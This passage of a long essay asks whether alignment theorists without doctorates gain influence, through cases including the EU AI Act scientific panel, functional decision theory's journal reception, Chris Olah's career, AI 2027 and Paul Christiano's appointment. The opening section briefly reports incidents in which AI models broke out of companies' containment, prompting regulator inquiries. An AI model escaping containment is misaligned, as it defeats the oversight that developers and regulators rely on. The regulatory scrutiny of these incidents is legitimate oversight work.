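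### From a seat to influence

Officials can appoint experts and then ignore their advice. The clearest evidence that the EU panel has had some influence is its contribution to the AI Office's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of AI models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result.

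The AI Office would probably have asked much of this anyway, since the incidents had been in the news for months. The episode is good evidence that officials took the panel seriously, but it is no evidence about whether they listened more closely to members with doctorates, because the Commission doesn't say which members wrote the questions.

Task assignments may eventually be better evidence of whether the Commission gives weight to a PhD. For each formal task, it can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It chooses them for their expertise, availability and other relevant factors, after consulting the chair. If members without PhDs rarely became rapporteurs on technical questions, the Commission might be favoring the degree even after admitting people without it. But the reason might instead be that those members have less technical experience or joined the panel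 for their knowledge of law or policy.

Moës has had access to officials outside the panel. Uuk reports that Moës and Ó hÉigeartaigh attended the Advisory Forum's November meeting to discuss how the bodies could work together. Two days later, the panel's leaders had a similar discussion with the AI Board, where national governments are represented. This access comes with the office of vice-chair, so it presumably doesn't depend on having a PhD.

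If at least three panel members ask, the chair can have the Commission's staff organise a hearing with outside experts or interested groups. The regulation sets no educational requirement for speakers, so a theorist without a PhD would mainly need three members who knew her work and thought the others should hear about it. Unlike a vote, a hearing does not oblige anyone to act on what she says.

Organisations that want to influence officials still look for academic support. In November 2026, The Future Society, which Moës was running in 2025, joined two other nonprofits in an open letter asking EU leaders to enforce the AI Act fully. According to Uuk, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including Russell, added their names. The nonprofits presumably thought that leaders would take the letter more seriously with a famous professor's signature, though many less famous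 people with PhDs could have signed without making much difference.

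## Cases of theorists with and without doctorates

Public critics of prominent people in alignment who lack doctorates have mostly attacked their arguments, forecasts or manner rather than their education. Paul Christiano has a PhD but still faced opposition when the US government appointed him in 2024, and the reported objections concerned his associations. These cases show what people have used in place of a doctorate, but they are a poor guide to how often those substitutes work.

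### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky taught himself and never attended high school or university. Nate Soares has a bachelor's degree. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a new account of how a rational agent should choose.

Suppose police arrest a woman and her clone and question them separately. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. According to causal decision theory, a leading theory among philosophers, the woman should choose the act with the best effects. She cannot affect what her clone does, and confessing shortens her sentence whatever the clone does, so she should confess. Her clone reasons identically, so both get five years. Under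 functional decision theory, she should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function that her clone also computes. If the output is silence, both stay silent and serve one year, so she should stay silent. The choice between the theories matters for AI because many identical copies of a program can run at once.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people who follow their theory do better in several such puzzles than people who follow causal decision theory. They also claim that their theory does better than causal decision theory's main rival, evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

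Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He advised the editors to accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems.

Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong, and his clearest example is blackmail. A victim can pay $1 to avoid an exposure that would hurt her as much as losing $1,000, and the blackmailer is good at predicting who will pay. Suppose, to use invented rates, that the blackmailer threatens 90% of the people who would pay and one in 10,000 of those who would refuse. Payers then lose 90 cents on average, and refusers lose ten cents. But someone who has already been threatened loses $1 by paying and $1,000 by refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares would tell her to refuse, because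 refusers do better on average. Schwarz calls this insane, since she can no longer choose not to be a victim. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

Schwarz also disputes the claim that followers of functional decision theory do better. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. A follower of the theory therefore has a child and is miserable, while a follower of causal decision theory stays childless and happy. Schwarz grants that selfish people might do better over a lifetime with functional decision theory, but he thinks people can get most of the same advantage by caring about others, or by being too proud to give in to a blackmailer.

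None of this was his reason for advising against publication as it stood. Schwarz says he is rarely convinced by published papers either, and he thought this one made a significant point. His referee's complaints were about how Yudkowsky and Soares had argued for it:

- They often ran together two questions, namely what would happen if a person took some action and what would happen if their theory recommended it.
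- They asked readers to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not in fact give, but did not explain how to work out what would follow. In ordinary mathematics, anything at all follows from a false statement.
- They claimed that a well-known theorem in support of causal decision theory could easily be adapted to theirs, although their theory seems to break the theorem's conditions.
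- They said that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, but the only meaning of "fair" that Schwarz could find to make this true was one tailored to their theory.
- They did not mention similar proposals by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher, and they ignored most of the detailed versions of causal decision theory.

A supervisor in a philosophy department would probably have caught the missing literature and the confusion between the two questions. This suggests that doctoral training would have helped, whether or not the degree itself mattered. But a doctorate would not have resolved the problem of false mathematical suppositions, which Yudkowsky and Soares had already named as the main open question for their theory.

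Schwarz writes that the editors rejected the paper "not because Yudkowsky and Soares are outsiders" but mainly because the presentation was not clear and accurate enough. This is believable because his objections are detailed and a reader can check each of them against the paper. But the finance experiment with the Nobel laureate suggests that he cannot be sure how he or the editors would have read the same paper if two professors had written it. Anonymous review would have given little protection against a credential effect because the paper had been online since 2017.

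The rejection did not trouble the theory's main audience, the rationalist community around the forum LessWrong. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, a point-by-point reply on that forum, calls some of his claims unfair and others plain wrong. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill says that many rationalists have long taken the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists have not. He sides with the academics, but he presents his criticism as a sign of respect and says that academics had discussed the theory little in public. A theorist can therefore have a large following but no standing among specialists in her own subject, and those specialists may never explain their objections to her.

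### The same theory with an academic co-author

MIRI announced in its *November 2019 Newsletter* that *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected in the field, had accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus" by Soares and Ben Levinstein. Levinstein has a doctorate in philosophy and teaches at the University of Illinois.

Their paper also defends functional decision theory. Its title comes from a puzzle about a man in Damascus who learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but he knows that Death has already predicted where he will be. If he follows causal decision theory, he cannot settle on a plan. Once he decides to stay, he has reason to think Death will be in Damascus, so he should flee. Once he decides to flee, he has reason to think Death will be in Aleppo, so he should stay. If he follows functional decision theory, he accepts that Death will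 be waiting in whichever city he chooses, so he stays and saves the cost of the journey.

Soares worked on both papers, but the added co-author's PhD may not explain why one was accepted and the other rejected. The papers have different texts, and they went to different referees, who may have had different standards. Soares had also had more time to learn from criticism of the theory by the time of the accepted paper.

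Luck could also explain the contrast. Schwarz says highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. Suppose both papers were much better than average and each had a one-in-five chance at its journal. Exactly one would be accepted about a third of the time, even if no referee cared who had written them.

Levinstein's training could have improved the paper, because he would have known which earlier work philosophers expect to see and which claims they would challenge. His name and university might also have impressed an editor, but only if the editor could see them. An academic co-author also vouches for the work by risking some of his own reputation on it. We can't tell from the two papers which of these mattered. Isolating the effect of his name would have required sending the same manuscript to comparable referees with and without it.

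The acceptance shows that a leading philosophy journal will publish a theorist without a doctorate. Someone in Soares's position can acquire missing expertise much faster by working with an academic than by spending five years in graduate school. But they must first persuade an academic to spend months on their idea, and someone who knows no philosophers may find this as hard as persuading a referee.

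### A book for the general public

Soares and Yudkowsky later wrote a book for people who don't read decision-theory papers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that AI companies are trying to build systems smarter than people at everything, and that everyone on Earth would die if they succeeded.

Reviewers who disliked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* led with complaints other than its two authors' lack of doctorates, though that was an easy target in a book predicting the end of humanity. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book less coherent than their earlier writing, with examples that don't quite make sense and premises that they do not fully explain. In her opening, she questions her own qualifications but not theirs. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the message important and the book a chore to read. An encyclopedia article on the book reports that Publishers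 Weekly praised its urgency but thought it presented very few opposing views.

Other reviewers focused on whether the argument was right. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls this the only question that matters about such a book. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) responded to the argument on its merits for Lawfare, a law and security publication that many people in government read.

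Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, came closer to questioning the authors' authority. Writing in the Guardian, he recalled that Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, and noted that the authors do not represent the scientific consensus. He also pointed out that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and habitually gloomy "and still be right". The failed prediction is a much better reason for caution than the missing degree, because it is direct evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement on the kind of question the book addresses, and would be even if he had a PhD.

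The publisher evidently thought readers would want reassurance from people with credentials. The book's website carries praise from Ben Bernanke, who won the Nobel economics prize and led the US Federal Reserve, and from the computer science professors Bart Selman and Scott Aaronson. Selman and Aaronson can judge claims about computing, while Bernanke, who is not an AI specialist, mostly lends the book his general standing. Aaronson wants people to read the book and debate its ideas, which doesn't require him to accept its conclusion.

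People who share MIRI's worries disagree about whether its bluntness helps. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, those who favour gradual measures think moderate language keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and would respond to a clear one. If the moderates are right, a theorist who speaks too bluntly could lose an official's attention whether or not she has a PhD.

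Among prominent American politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders has come closest to the book's position. In September 2026 he announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and repeated his demand for a pause in advanced AI development. No prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). This doesn't show that the book persuaded him. Axios notes that AI companies themselves admit they may be unable to control the systems they are releasing. Sanders had earlier called for urgent action after meetings with unnamed industry leaders, according to Gambino's report from Stanford, *‘Slow this thing down’*.

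Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a protest in San Francisco where Soares and David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, both spoke against developing superintelligence. Of the two, only Krueger has a doctorate. A protest is a poor test of credibility with officials, because most people in the crowd already agree with the speakers.

### Chris Olah and interpretability

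Chris Olah, who has no degree, helped found modern interpretability research and co-founded Anthropic. He works mainly by experiment, so readers can check more of his claims than they could a pure theorist's. His case is useful because he has described in detail what he did instead of a doctorate.

In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah says he left university to support an acquaintance whom police had wrongly accused of making bombs. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave $100,000 to people under 20 to work on their own projects. He thinks the approval mattered more than the money. Adults who had opposed his plans "totally came around" once an outside organisation had backed him. The fellowship therefore gave him some of the credibility that a degree would have, before he had done any research in machine learning.

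Olah then found a substitute for doctoral training. He attended a seminar run by Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks. For six months to a year, Nielsen treated him much like one of his own graduate students. Olah also wrote to researchers he wanted to work with, and once spent a week on an email to Yoshua Bengio, who had advertised for doctoral students. Bengio's group accepted him even though he had no bachelor's degree, but he decided not to go.

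A good doctoral programme had offered Olah a place, so he had the ability that such programmes select for. His later career shows that someone with that ability can succeed without a doctorate, but it shows much less about an applicant whom every programme would reject.

After Olah gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean, one of the company's most senior engineers, took him on as an intern. Olah joined Google Brain, a research group of only about 30 people, and learned from colleagues who were generous with their time. He spent much of the two-year internship trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, which few others were studying.

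His published work gradually replaced these early endorsements. Olah was the second author of the 2015 article that introduced DeepDream, which produces strange images by amplifying the patterns that parts of a neural network respond to. He co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential list of research questions, and helped develop feature visualisation, which shows more precisely what a part of a network detects. His blog explained difficult ideas with clear illustrations and attracted millions of readers. He also helped found *Distill*, a journal that valued such explanations. Olah says that neither his art nor his knowledge of machine learning was exceptional, but that for a time he may have been the best person in the world at combining them.

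Olah has no doctorate, but colleagues often assumed that he had one. Some PhD students called him "Dr. Olah" and asked to be his interns, apparently inferring the degree from his job at Google. A university later encouraged him to apply for a professorship, which surprised him. In his experience, machine learning institutions mainly care about impressive results.

The main formal obstacle he describes is immigration. Because he had no bachelor's degree, he needed the American visa for people of extraordinary ability. Without a visa, he could only visit the San Francisco area during his fellowship. He also missed out on the friendships people make at university.

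Olah does not recommend his own path to most people. He thinks almost everyone who writes to ask him whether to attend university should go, because few people work hard for years without outside pressure. He considers a large project completed on one's own initiative a good test of whether a person can work that way. He advises people considering a doctorate to compare the particular research groups they could join, at universities and in industry, and choose the one where they would learn most. He entered the field when it was small and growing fast, which he says made entry easier. A newcomer today would compete with thousands of fellowship applicants for a mentor like Nielsen.

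### Daniel Kokotajlo and "AI 2027"

On his forum profile, Kokotajlo describes himself as a former philosophy PhD student who left to work at research nonprofits and then at OpenAI. *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, a biographical article, lists a bachelor's from Notre Dame in 2014 and a master's from the University of North Carolina in 2017, both in philosophy. Like William Saunders, who left a doctorate before writing his thesis, he has much of the training for a PhD but didn't finish the degree.

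Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He then founded the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of the decade. The scenario ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

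According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, the scenario drew more than a million readers within weeks, including Vice President JD Vance. Few theorists, with or without a doctorate, reach a reader that senior, though his reading it doesn't show that he believed it or acted on it. In 2026 the same team published a proposal, "AI 2040: Plan A", which Rodriguez and Cox describe as a scenario where the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI development. The first scenario's readership made this proposal more likely to get a hearing, but governments had not adopted it.

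Interviewers introduced Kokotajlo by his work. On the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, Ross Douthat described him as an AI researcher who had written a dramatic forecast. Lawfare described him as a former OpenAI researcher and head of his organisation. A general audience could infer from his time at OpenAI that he had seen a leading company from the inside. His resignation on principle probably also made his warnings harder to dismiss as marketing.

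He also had a record as a forecaster. In 2021 he had written a blog post predicting AI development up to 2026. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that it got many things right and many wrong but "overall held up pretty well". That is his own assessment, but anyone can reread the post and judge it for themselves. The post is direct evidence of his ability to predict AI progress, which a doctorate in philosophy would have done little to show.

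His co-authors strengthened the case in the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents Eli Lifland as the top-ranked forecaster in a contest run by the research institute RAND, and Thomas Larsen as a former head of an organisation that advises American policymakers. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, helped with the writing and brought a large readership. A philosopher was the useful co-author for "Cheating Death in Damascus" because its audience was philosophers, but AI 2027 was a forecast for the public and officials, so forecasting results and a popular blog were more useful than a professor's name.

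Some academics were unimpressed. Ali Farhadi, a computer science professor who heads the Allen Institute for AI, told the New York Times when the scenario appeared that it did not seem grounded in scientific evidence or in how AI was developing. More data would have answered that objection better than a PhD. Kokotajlo has an advantage over most theorists because his predictions have dates and can be checked. If AI progress follows his scenario closely or departs from it badly, readers can update their opinion of him without considering his credentials.

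### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano has the education that a cautious official might look for, with a bachelor's degree in mathematics from MIT and a PhD in computer science from Berkeley. He also led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, helped pioneer training models on human feedback, and founded ARC, where he worked on theory.

In April 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The month before, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* had reported that staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency, were threatening to resign over the expected appointment.

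They reportedly feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and longtermism gives great weight to humanity's distant future. One source also complained that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without telling staff. The appointment reportedly came directly from Raimondo. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, which quotes coverage by Ars Technica, links the opposition to his views on the danger of AI. Christiano was known for putting the chance of a catastrophic outcome as high as 50%.

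The evidence for a staff revolt is weak. VentureBeat relied on two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say that either worked at the agency. The complaints it reported did not include Christiano's qualifications, and Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called him "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But Kaushik understood why scientists used to careful measurement might be nervous about a programme to evaluate hypothetical dangers.

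The doctorate may still have helped Christiano. Without it, opponents could also have complained about his education, and Raimondo would have had one less answer to them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* gives the degrees of all five people she appointed that day, four of whom have PhDs. But it describes Christiano's work first and his degrees last, and it also lists a colleague's bachelor's degree in political science, so listing degrees may just be standard in such announcements.

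A degree can ease doubts about competence, but these critics were worried about Christiano's values and the influence of a movement. A theorist who expects the same suspicion would gain more from an open hiring process, or from colleagues outside the movement who could vouch for her, than from another qualification.

### What took the place of the degree

| Case | Highest degree | What helped most | Most receptive audience | Main objection or obstacle |
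|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Functional Decision Theory" | Yudkowsky none, Soares bachelor's | An existing following | Rationalist community | Unclear and inaccurate presentation |
| "Cheating Death in Damascus" | Soares bachelor's, Levinstein PhD | Probably an academic co-author | Philosophy journal | None known |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yudkowsky none, Soares bachelor's | Endorsements, a clear message | General readers | Weak examples, past failed prediction |
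| Chris Olah | None | Mentor, Google, checkable research | Machine learning researchers | Visa rules |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Master's | OpenAI job, earlier forecast, co-authors | General readers, some officials | Weak evidence for the forecast |
| Paul Christiano | PhD | Research record, minister's support | Commerce Department | Ties to effective altruism, rushed hiring |

The authors without doctorates did well with the public and worst with philosophers, who were the best able to check their arguments. In theory the reverse should happen, because people who cannot check an argument have more reason to rely on credentials. One reason for the result is that Schwarz did check, and found faults. Another is that a popular book succeeds if one person in a thousand buys it, even if many others reject it because its author has no PhD, while a journal article has to satisfy two or three particular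 referees and an editor.

Fame of this kind doesn't guarantee that an official will believe a theorist when making a decision. Vance read "AI 2027", but nobody has shown that he would give Kokotajlo's advice on a technical question as much weight as a professor's.

Most of the substitutes for a doctorate also depended on someone having already accepted the person. Kokotajlo could mention OpenAI because OpenAI had hired him. Colleagues assumed Olah had a PhD because he worked at Google. A missing degree probably matters less with each such endorsement, and most to a theorist who has none yet, which was Olah's position before his fellowship. His first supporters were one funder and one mentor, and a theorist without either might need a doctoral programme to find them.

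### The people nobody writes about

These cases are documented because the people in them became well known. This is true even of the best-documented failure, the rejection of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Schwarz normally keeps his referee reports private, but he published this one because Yudkowsky and Soares were prominent outsiders. If the editors had rejected the same paper by two unknown theorists, he would probably not have published his report, and hardly anyone would have heard of the rejection.

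Looking only at theorists who succeeded can be misleading. Suppose that 500 theorists without doctorates and 500 with them try to make a name for themselves, and that 10 of the first group and 50 of the second succeed. A long article about the ten without doctorates might lead readers to conclude that the degree hardly matters, even though theorists without it succeeded only a fifth as often.

If audiences are harder on people without doctorates, the successful ten will also tend to have been better or luckier than their counterparts with PhDs. Olah, for example, had an offer from Bengio's group before he was well known, and skipping graduate school as he did would not give an ordinary theorist the same ability.

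For the same reason, the scarcity of complaints about missing degrees is weak evidence that credentials don't matter. A reader who stops at the author's biography does not write a review, and an official who chooses a professor's report over another rarely records why. Public criticism comes from people who decided that the work deserved an answer. If lacking a doctorate does hurt credibility, most of the harm would come from people who dismissed the work without reading it.

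The bias can also run the other way, because journalists have no reason to profile a theorist with a PhD whose papers nobody cites, and there are probably many of those. A fairer study would start with everyone who posted a paper on alignment theory in a past year, such as 2018, and record their education and what happened to each paper over the next five years, including the papers that got no response.
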